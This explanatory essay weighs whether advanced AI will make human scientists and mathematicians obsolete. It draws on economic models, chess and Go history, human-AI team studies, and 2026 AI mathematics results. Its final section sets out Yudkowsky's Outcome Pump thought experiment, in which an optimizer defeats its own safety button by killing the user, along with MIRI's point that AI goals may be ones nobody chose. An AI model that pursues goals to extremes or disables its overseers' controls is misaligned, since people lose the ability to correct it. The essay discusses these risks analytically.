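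Amodei listed five things that limit what intelligence can achieve. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. Laws and habits slow the use of new inventions, and physics sets absolute limits. He expected AI to find ways around most of these over time, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces one on live animals. This implies that research would start near the top row of the table and move down.

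Amodei estimated that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. His estimate rests on the claim that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR or a new kind of microscope, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thought such discoveries could happen at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes at will.

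The CRISPR story is decent evidence that biology was short of insight in at least one case. But CRISPR was an idea that worked, and judging how much insight alone is worth would also require counting the equally clever ideas that failed in the laboratory. An AI with ten times as many ideas would need somewhere to test them. Scientists who make one great discovery also tend to get better laboratories and more money, which may help explain why they make another.

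Amodei pointed out that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and researchers need huge studies to detect such a small benefit and weigh it against the side effects. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. If AI produced much better drugs, trials could be shorter. A drug that slowed aging might still take many years to test, so Amodei suggested that the field may most need a reliable biomarker, a measurable sign of aging that a drug could not improve without slowing aging itself. Checking such a biomarker against how long people live would also take time, although researchers might shorten the wait by using stored blood from people who have since died.

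He doubted that anyone could fit a century of biology into one year, though he was open to a thousand years' worth in five to ten. Both views can hold if some delays are fixed and research can otherwise proceed on many fronts at once. Human biologists also have less protection in his forecast than his list of limits might suggest, because the AI he describes chooses the experiments and either controls laboratory robots or instructs people, much as a senior scientist instructs graduate students.

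### A worker who is worse at everything

Comparative advantage gives people a role even if the AI is better at every task and never has to wait for an experiment, because they can free it for more valuable work. Suppose a laboratory has one computer running an AI and one chemist. In a day, the AI can produce 100 molecule designs or 50 test reports, and the chemist can produce one design or five reports. If she writes five reports, she saves the AI a tenth of a day, in which it can produce ten more designs, while she could have produced only one in her day. The laboratory gains from employing her if she costs less than those ten designs are worth and checking her reports doesn't use up the time she saved.

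The gain limits her pay. If the laboratory can rent a second computer with a copy of the AI for $500 a day, it will pay her at most $50 for her five reports, because $50 of computer time produces the same five. If the rent falls to $100, the most she can earn is $10. If food and housing cost $30 a day, she can still sell her reports but can no longer live on what she earns, even though she is as good at her job as before and the AI is no better at it.

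In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss comparative advantage by comparing people to ants. Some economists argue that even a creature far superior to ants might want to trade with them, since any task it did itself would take time away from another. But the creature might also want the land under the anthill, and comparative advantage doesn't determine who owns that land.

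### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic on economics, works out what would happen to wages if computers could do every job. He treats AGI as a set of recipes for turning computing power into any kind of work, including physical work through machines. Each kind of work takes a certain amount of computing, and the total available is finite but growing. People may therefore go on doing some jobs long after computers can do them, because the computing would be more useful elsewhere.

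The model divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited economic growth requires either that people or machines do more of it or that the value of each extra hour of it rises without limit. This definition is looser than a strict ceiling on output, since experiments would qualify even under the easy-replacement formula above, where the value of an extra experiment rises without limit as thinking increases. Restrepo lists energy, logistics, security and the advancement of science as likely bottlenecks. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing without more of it, which he says may be true of hospitality, literature, customer support and academic economics.

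In the long run, computers do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Restrepo argues that people and AI cannot each stick to what they are relatively good at forever, even though comparative advantage seems to recommend it. If people alone did some of the essential jobs, the output of those jobs would stay fixed while everything else grew with computing power, and those jobs would hold back the economy until computers did them too.

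From then on human labor and computing power add to each other instead of multiplying. If Q is the computing power in the economy and H the computing it would take to do the work of all the people, output in the simplest case is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where A is what a unit of computing adds to output. A person's wage is the value of the computing she saves, as in the chemist's case. Restrepo concludes that AGI "does not render human skills obsolete; it revalues them". People in his model are unnecessary for growth but still add something.

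How much they add depends on Q, and his figures eventually make that amount tiny. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that the world's computers might one day perform 10^54. At the higher brain estimate, ten million scientists would perform 10^25, a negligible fraction of 10^54. But he puts the current computer total at about 10^21, equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, so by this measure computing power would have to grow at least a hundredfold to match the world's scientists. Chan and colleagues, who started from what today's AI systems cost to run rather than from the brain, thought that a single company could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. The gap between the estimates is large enough to move the date of human obsolescence by many years.

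Restrepo also argues that workers as a group could not end up poorer. If some of them moved to a zone without AGI and produced things in the old way, they would earn the old wages there. In a competitive economy that already uses its workers as productively as possible, moving them cannot raise total output, so they must have been earning at least that much outside the zone. If cheap chips lower the chemist's pay in dollars, food must become cheap as well.

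The argument works only if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. The people in the zone also need farmland and electricity, and the owners of data centers may be able to outbid them for both. Food might then stay expensive while the computing that sets the chemist's wage became cheap, and she could starve even though the economy was richer than ever. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails in this case. He adds that AGI could expand the supply of land and energy, and that the sum of wages and income from land would still rise, though the gain could go to landowners. Even where the proof holds, it shows only that total wages would not fall, so people with one kind of skill could lose while others gained.

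News coverage made Restrepo's conclusion sound more reassuring than it is. Fortune (2026) reported that, in his view, AI would leave most human work alone because it isn't important enough to replace. Restrepo raises this only as an "intriguing possibility" for much of today's work, and he mostly means supplementary jobs. In research, he assumes that every scientific task is a bottleneck, so computers eventually do all of them. If progress in algorithms limits the pace of automation, scientists who can do the last task that computers cannot may earn a large premium for a few years, then lose it abruptly when computers learn the task.

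Restrepo's model takes the growth of computing as given and assumes that the efficiency of AI eventually settles at a fixed level, so his finding that AGI need not cause explosive growth follows largely from those assumptions. He also assumes that computing can expand any kind of work without limit, which does not hold for a trial that takes ten years because people age slowly. The paper's title comes from its closing claim that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, but that after AGI "we would not be missed".

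### AI as normal technology

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, disputes the view of AI behind the obsolescence claim. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects. They treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and predict that it will change the economy over decades. Although they don't expect progress in AI methods to stop, they argue that a new method has no economic effect until somebody builds a useful product with it and organizations change how they work. Narayanan's slides based on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate these stages with language models, then a code editor built on them, then individuals who make simple apps for themselves, and finally a world in which software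 is extremely personalized.

The main precedent is electricity, which did little for factory productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed hiring and training. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and more slowly still where mistakes are dangerous. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it worked best when someone had already spotted the infection.

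They also think the outside world limits what AI can learn. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better technology allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. But this took over two decades, because developers could not let a bad car practice freely on real streets. Much of what an organization knows is not written down, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy requires experiments on people, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay says that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow a rapid increase in such experiments.

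An AI that was better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at redesigning factories. It could staff a new company, which would have no old habits to change, and take customers from companies that adapted slowly. It would still need permits, buildings and customers who trusted it. But slow adoption is weak evidence that human scientists would still matter, because a hospital might wait fifteen years to use a treatment that an AI had discovered without human help.

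Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people are powerful because of their tools and knowledge, which have changed enormously since prehistoric times while human biology has barely changed. They therefore think AI should be compared with people using AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone would be the more intelligent of the two. They predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people with simple tools at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think the best human forecasting teams are already nearly as accurate as the available information allows.

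In its reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid progress toward superintelligence, disputes the claims about slow adoption, speed limits and the incoherence of superintelligence. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, objected that evolution on the African savanna never selected for accurate forecasts, so it would be surprising if people had reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor responded that he had ignored their main point, which was about people using tools, not unaided brains.

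Their response deals with Alexander's objection but not with the obsolescence claim. A person with an AI can always do at least as well as the AI alone by leaving everything to it. They concede that this is about all a person can usefully do in chess. If research became like chess, human teams with AI would still match the best AI, but the people would add nothing. Their case against obsolescence therefore depends on their prediction that few real tasks are like chess, an empirical claim that could turn out false one field at a time.

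They expect people's work to shift toward specifying what AI should do and overseeing it, much as factory workers went from manual labor to supervising machines. Even if AI one day automates all of today's tasks, they argue, people will have moved on to tasks that are not yet automated. They do not want a person to approve every decision an AI makes, since reviewers under pressure either approve decisions without checking them or lose out to less careful competitors. They prefer audits, monitoring, limits on what each system can access, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. They think market forces should encourage this oversight because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. But if AI became more reliable than its supervisors, the same market forces would encourage companies to dismiss them, and people would keep the job only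 if the law required it or if nobody could safely trust the AI's aims.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that a disappointing new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, because they never predicted that AI progress would stall. They argue that even a self-improving AI could not remove external limits such as regulation, but they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this kind of self-improvement. The original essay describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's and does not predict what comes after it. A defender of the obsolescence claim could accept their account of the next few decades and place superintelligence later.

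The guide also says that a reader can accept their economic argument without their safety argument, or the reverse. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, agreed that AI would affect jobs slowly but not that its risks were normal. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in May 2026 in their newsletter, which they had renamed *AI as Normal Technology* after the essay, that the two arguments rest on different premises. The jobs forecast relies on organizations changing slowly. Someone who wants to use AI to cause harm doesn't need to wait for organizations to change, so the argument about misuse relies instead on society's ability to strengthen its defenses.

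## What AI's record in games, mathematics and research shows about human experts

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a person has little to add to a chess program, but they expect few real tasks to turn out like chess. The history of AI helps in assessing this prediction because it shows how long AI has stayed within the range of human ability in a field, and how long experts could still improve on what it did alone after it passed the best people. A program could play badly for decades and then need no human help within a few years of becoming champion, or it could overtake specialists quickly and still do better with a specialist's help.

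### How long AI stays within the human range

In *The Problem*, MIRI claims that as soon as AI can do a task at all, or very soon afterwards, it "vastly outstrips any human's ability". MIRI considers this pattern almost too common to mention, and thinks it would be very strange if it did not hold for novel science and engineering. Critics objected that the claim is false for chess, Go, mathematics, essay writing, coding and even recognizing a dog in a picture, all of which AI did poorly for years before it did them well. One defender of the essay agreed that the sentence exaggerated and suggested a milder version, in which people can usually keep up for only a handful of years once AI can compete with professionals.

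In 1967 Mac Hack, a program written at MIT, became the first to beat a person in a chess tournament. Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988. Its successor at IBM, Deep Blue, won a match against Kasparov, then world champion, in 1997. In Go, Albert Zobrist's program could beat a beginner by about 1968, but no program beat a professional without a head start until October 2015, when DeepMind's AlphaGo won all five games of a match against the European champion, Fan Hui. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, five months later, and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017.

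| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Beat a beginner or ordinary player | 1967 | about 1968 |
| Beat a grandmaster or professional on even terms | 1988 | 2015 |
| Beat the top player in a match | 1997 | 2017 |
| Time from ordinary player to top player | 30 years | about 49 years |
| Time from professional to top player | 9 years | under 2 years |

These dates refute the original claim and fit the milder one fairly well. MIRI's own example is that within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest Go professionals to never losing one against the best. That is roughly right, but it covers only progress from near the top of the human range. MIRI also cites AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about Go to playing far better than any person after three days of training, but engineers had already worked on the problem for about half a century. Training time still matters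 for what happens next, because engineers can reuse a working method very quickly.

For several years after Deep Blue's victory, the best chess players could still compete with the top programs. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew an eight-game match with the program Deep Fritz, and he lost to a later version in 2006. A program that plays far better than humans can also have weaknesses. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won fourteen of fifteen games against KataGo, a leading Go program, by exploiting a weakness that researchers had found using another program.

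AI seems to have passed through the human range much faster in mathematics. According to *FrontierMath*, a project of the research organization Epoch AI, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. By the end of 2025, AI systems were solving problems intended to be solvable only by top experts. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers thinks that during 2026 AI rose from about the level of a mediocre doctoral student to nearly that of a top researcher. This is one person's impression, though a well-informed one. On a stricter reading of MIRI's "at all", AI might have entered the human range in 1956, when a program called the Logic Theorist proved theorems in elementary logic, and taken seventy years to pass through it.

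If AI moves slowly through the range of human ability, that does not refute the claim that human skill would become obsolete, but it gives people more time beforehand, for instance to study systems about as capable as themselves. The dates for chess and Go are a poor guide to how fast a stronger AI would improve, because people did all the engineering for those systems. If AI systems take over that work, they could move through the human range more quickly in the remaining fields.

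### Human partners in chess and in experiments

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player consults a computer. In 1998 he and Veselin Topalov drew such a match 3–3 in León, Spain, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. The computers protected both men from tactical mistakes, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

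In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines. People with ordinary computers did better than Hydra, a specialized chess machine that played alone. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers and beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their success to a better process. He said their skill at getting the programs to look deeply at the right positions made up for knowing less about chess.

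This story illustrates expertise losing its value at least as well as it illustrates the lesson people often draw from it, that a human and a machine together will beat a machine alone. By 2005 a grandmaster's knowledge of chess was already less useful than an amateur's skill at managing chess programs, and as the programs improved, that skill came to add little too.

Nobody can say exactly when human partners stopped being useful to chess programs. Players of correspondence chess, who have days for each move, are allowed to consult programs, and nearly all games between the top players now end in draws, so a human partner seldom changes the result. The draws do not prove that the partner adds nothing, since a game between two flawless players might always be a draw. If the partnership was useful from 1997 until some time in the 2010s, it was useful for less than 25 years.

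Researchers have also tested such partnerships outside chess. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, a small but not negligible shortfall. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI, but to make the results worse when the AI was better.

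A competent person can do harm by overruling an AI that is usually right. Suppose an AI diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly, and a doctor overrules it on 20 of them. She is right about 7 of those, but the AI was right about the other 13, so together they diagnose only 84 patients correctly. The doctor would have helped only if she had known when to overrule the AI, which is difficult when the AI is rarely wrong.

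These results support the strongest meaning of "obsolete", in which a person adds nothing or even makes the results worse. But the experiments mostly used short tasks and AI systems that are now several years old, and many of the participants were not experts. Combinations of people and AI did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions, though only a small share of the results concerned creation. The losses show that common ways of combining people with a better-performing AI work badly. An employer could instead let the AI decide and ask people only for information it lacks, but few of the experiments tested anything like that.

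### Open problems with a fixed budget

The strongest recent evidence comes from mathematics, partly because a computer can check some proofs. But in October 2025 the OpenAI executive Kevin Weil wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found solutions that were already in print, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main catalog of Erdős problems, had listed the ten problems as open only because he did not know of any solution.

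In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In August the company presented ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that such models were "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

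A company can announce its successes without mentioning how often it failed. Epoch therefore set up a test with published rules and asked Bloom to choose the problems. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he selected 68 of the 652 problems that were still open, choosing for importance and difficulty. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The model must write its answer in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

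Epoch ran five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, which brought its total to five problems.

| Problem in Bloom's catalog | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
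| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Many universities pay a mathematician more than that for a year. The comparison favors the AI but is incomplete, because nobody knows how long people would have needed for these five, and the AI did not solve the other 63 with the money Epoch spent.

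Astra solved two problems on every attempt but never solved most of the others, although Epoch gave it two to five attempts at most of them. Running thousands of extra copies might therefore have added little on the hardest problems, which is a reason to be careful with calculations that count each copy of an AI as another researcher. Repeated attempts did help on problems 1, 548 and 571.

Astra may have been better at mathematics than its score suggests, because writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. The proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. A later version in Lean was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to prove from scratch a deep theorem that the original cited.

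The test measured one generation of models, and its result was soon out of date. By October 29, 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, counting solutions by anyone and by any method. Many of the new solutions came from a single OpenAI release, five weeks after Epoch published Astra's score.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts about 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model produced them. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important statement about which problems computers cannot solve even approximately in a reasonable time.

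OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims complete solutions to 63 percent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent. On these figures, the model completely solved about 6 percent of the problems. The true rate might be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it thought significant enough, but it would be lower if many of the proofs are wrong. An average result used a modest amount of computing, about as much as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a subscription version of OpenAI's chatbot.

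Only 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and mathematicians outside OpenAI have yet to confirm most of the rest. The company withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. It also repaired fourteen others. These numbers are a poor estimate of the total errors, since hardly anyone had had time to read the manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He has also asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

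There is also some doubt about how much people helped the model. OpenAI told reporters that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advised treating this claim as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. If its staff gave hints, chose between drafts or steered the model away from dead ends, human experts would deserve part of the credit. The Lean proofs cannot settle this, because a proof can be correct whoever suggested its ideas.

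OpenAI announced three more results on October 26. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company's model had proved the Kakeya conjecture, about the space needed to turn a needle, in every number of dimensions, and had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. The third claim is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI has not published it, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999, are among those checking the disproof, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

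Even if a fair number of these claims fail, the Lean proofs are good evidence that AI can solve some mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. They do not show that AI is better than mathematicians at every kind of problem, since the model apparently failed on thousands. They are also weak evidence about where progress will stop, because the model might be close to the limit of present methods, or its successor might solve many of the problems it could not.

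### What is left for mathematicians

A successful Lean check confirms that a proof follows from its premises. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about OpenAI's August results. This human review can find discrepancies that a Lean check does not. In September, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, together with a Lean version. According to Hindustan Times, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two separate proofs.

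Another task for experts is reading the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career. According to *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, she found the manuscript of its proof so badly written that she could not read it without an AI's help. The proof used a strange new construction, and its citations were often irrelevant. She asked the AI Astra what a central component was meant to achieve, and it answered by combining claims from all over the paper. Aaronson thought almost no human yet understood any of the new proofs.

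This gives mathematicians plenty to do, but it doesn't clearly show whether they add anything. Moshkovitz was using one AI to help her understand a result that another had found. Her work makes the result more valuable if people need to understand a proof before they can use it or build on it. But if the next AI can use the result directly, mathematics could advance without her, and she would want to understand the result only for its own sake. She imagined a "heavenly" future for mathematicians who have creative ideas that AI can help to check and carry out. That future requires that AI continue to lack such ideas, or at least that human ideas remain worth the time it takes to examine them.

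Human mathematicians were not far behind on some of these problems. Three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result because they had heard rumors of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Many others have started working with AI. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25 percent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April, and 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution. These figures probably leave out some people who used AI without mentioning it. They suggest that most mathematicians who use AI still believe they do the main work themselves, though they are not impartial judges of that.

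### Who chooses the question

Erdős posed the problems in Epoch's test, and Bloom chose the best ones, so the test cannot show whether AI recognizes a question worth asking. OpenAI's release may involve more machine judgment. Some of its questions were very specialized or went against what experts believed. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at the company would have thought of them and suggested that the model had posed them itself. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can produce questions that surprise specialists, although people may still have decided which results were worth publishing.

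Research on AI gives more direct evidence, because it combines programming that a computer can check with decisions that it cannot. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

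Two cases are too few to estimate how often AI would fail. The authors were also judging rival answers to their own questions, and researchers may prefer approaches that resemble theirs. But if their judgment was sound, these agents could do the work of a research engineer but not that of a good researcher. The study cannot show that this gap will last. Engineers know how to reward an AI for writing code that runs correctly. Rewarding good research taste is harder, but human scientists acquire it somehow, and an AI might too.

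In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully over four to eight hours. This figure leaves out failed tasks. An intervention may be anything from a brief correction to a rescue, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the final result depended on the person.

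In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic disclosed that it had used its own models to make the ratings. If the models overrate the importance of what Claude does, the estimate will be too high, and outsiders don't have the records to check it.

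If the 26 percent figure is accurate and Claude completed that share of the work instantly, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74, by Amdahl's law), other things being equal. The real effect could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller because people have to check what it does. The growth since February is more striking than the level, but extrapolating from it is risky because companies may give an AI the easiest quarter of the work first.

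### Why laboratory results differ

An AI that usually fails can still be useful in mathematics, because a computer can easily check a proof written in Lean. If an AI produces a hundred attempted proofs and six are correct, a computer can find the six, usually without taking up a mathematician's time. If it proposes a hundred drugs and six work, somebody has to make and test the drugs to find out which. A stronger AI might propose fewer bad ones, but success in mathematics gives little idea of how many fewer. Code lies somewhere between the two, because tests show whether a program does what they check for, but not whether it is the program people needed.

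Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could substitute for laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of practical tasks, of the kind virologists do, with either AI chatbots and the internet or the internet alone. Only 5.2 percent of those with AI completed the central tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In one of these, growing cells, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

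The trial suggests that good written advice does not quickly turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. It used the models of mid-2025, and so few people finished the central tasks that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested only part of the obsolescence claim, because the AI could only advise people who lacked manual training. It did not test whether AI could replace the scientist who plans the experiments, or what AI could do with an experienced technician or a robot. The same result with a much stronger AI would show only that manual skill was still scarce.

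Two disputes show how hard it can be to tell what an AI contributed. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters. The *New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. According to Infobae, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which the company denied.

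In the enzyme case both accounts could be true, since Claude may have noticed something in the group's findings that its members had missed. The discovery would then have needed their four years of work, though that work alone would not have been enough. A later AI might still need data that only such a group could collect. Finding out how much the experts added would require giving the same AI the same problem without their unpublished findings and seeing how far it got.

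## The case that a superhuman AI is either safe to command or deadly

An AI that did not need human scientists could still be pleasant to live with. People who accept the two-outcome claim think this would happen only if its makers gave it the right aims. The older argument for this view is that people would ask a powerful AI for the wrong thing. The newer one is that developers do not know how to make an AI pursue any particular aim.

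### Three kinds of genie

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* divides genies into three kinds: those you can safely tell to do whatever you should wish for, those for which no wish is safe, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent.

The claim that an AI must be either safe or deadly applies only to very powerful systems. If a spam filter's aims are slightly wrong, it hides a few legitimate emails and its owner adjusts it. Anyone who applies the argument to a particular system therefore has to show that the system is powerful enough.

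Yudkowsky's list leaves out powerful genies that are safe with some wishes and dangerous with others, because he thought people care about too many things for any short wish to protect them all. He argued for this with an imaginary machine.

### The Outcome Pump

The Outcome Pump has no mind. It contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, so its user only ever experiences a history in which the outcome did occur. The user can also make a reset more likely after some outcomes than after others. If the pump resets 99 percent of the time after heads and 1 percent of the time after tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times out of 100. In general,

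final chance of an outcome ∝ ordinary chance × (1 − chance of a reset)

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

In Yudkowsky's story, your elderly mother is in a burning building and you are in a wheelchair. The pump does not understand English, so you show it her photograph and make a reset less likely the farther she gets from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, away from the center.

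For example, suppose, using invented numbers, that without the pump there is a 1 percent chance that a neighbor carries her out to 20 meters from the center, and a 0.001 percent chance that an explosion throws her 200 meters. Otherwise she stays inside. The pump multiplies the odds of rescue relative to staying inside by some factor k, and the odds of the explosion relative to rescue by the same factor.

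| Outcome | No pump | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 99% | 91% | 47% | 0.1% |
| A neighbor carries her out | 1% | 9% | 48% | 9% |
| An explosion throws her out | 0.001% | 0.1% | 5% | 91% |

The wish is the same in every column. A weak pump mostly leaves her where she is, a stronger one gives her the best chance, and a very strong one almost certainly kills her. MIRI similarly argues that many goals are safe for a weak AI but dangerous for a capable one that pursues them to the extreme.

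You could try to fix the wish by forbidding explosions, but in the story your mother then falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. You could also forbid falls, crumbling walls, and rescue workers who bring out her body after the fire has burned down. Each condition rules out one bad way to get her out that you thought of, and the pump then uses another.

People are bad at listing these routes because they never seriously consider plans they would hate. Yudkowsky gives the example of some early biologists who thought that if nature favored groups with small populations, animals would evolve to restrain their own breeding. The biologists had considered only the solutions they would have chosen themselves. When experimenters selected for small populations in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.

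The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. The makers set the pump to avoid, almost above all else, a future in which you press the button. As you reach for it, a burning beam falls and crushes you. Your death is one way to keep the button unpressed, so the safeguard has the same flaw as the wish.

You could improve the wish by asking for your mother's survival instead of her distance from the building. But you also care whether she is badly burned or traumatized by the rescue. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, though you would rather avoid it. You would probably not accept another person's death, but you might be unsure if that person were a murderer. The pump's way of saving her could involve any of these judgments, and you cannot tell beforehand which ones. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A genie that shared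 all of your morality would already be trying to save her, so you would not need to make a wish.

This conclusion is probably too strong. Much of the harm in the example comes from asking for as much distance as possible. If you had made a reset equally unlikely for every distance beyond 20 meters, the neighbor's rescue would again be a thousand times likelier than the explosion. The pump would tend to produce whichever way out was ordinarily most likely. In a burning building that might still be a fall from a window, so asking for a set distance is much safer than asking for the most distance possible, but it still isn't safe.

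### Goals that nobody chose

By 2025 MIRI thought developers were too far from being able to "make wishes" for this to be the main danger. Following Evan Hubinger and colleagues, it distinguishes outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal for an AI, from inner alignment, which is getting that goal into the AI at all.

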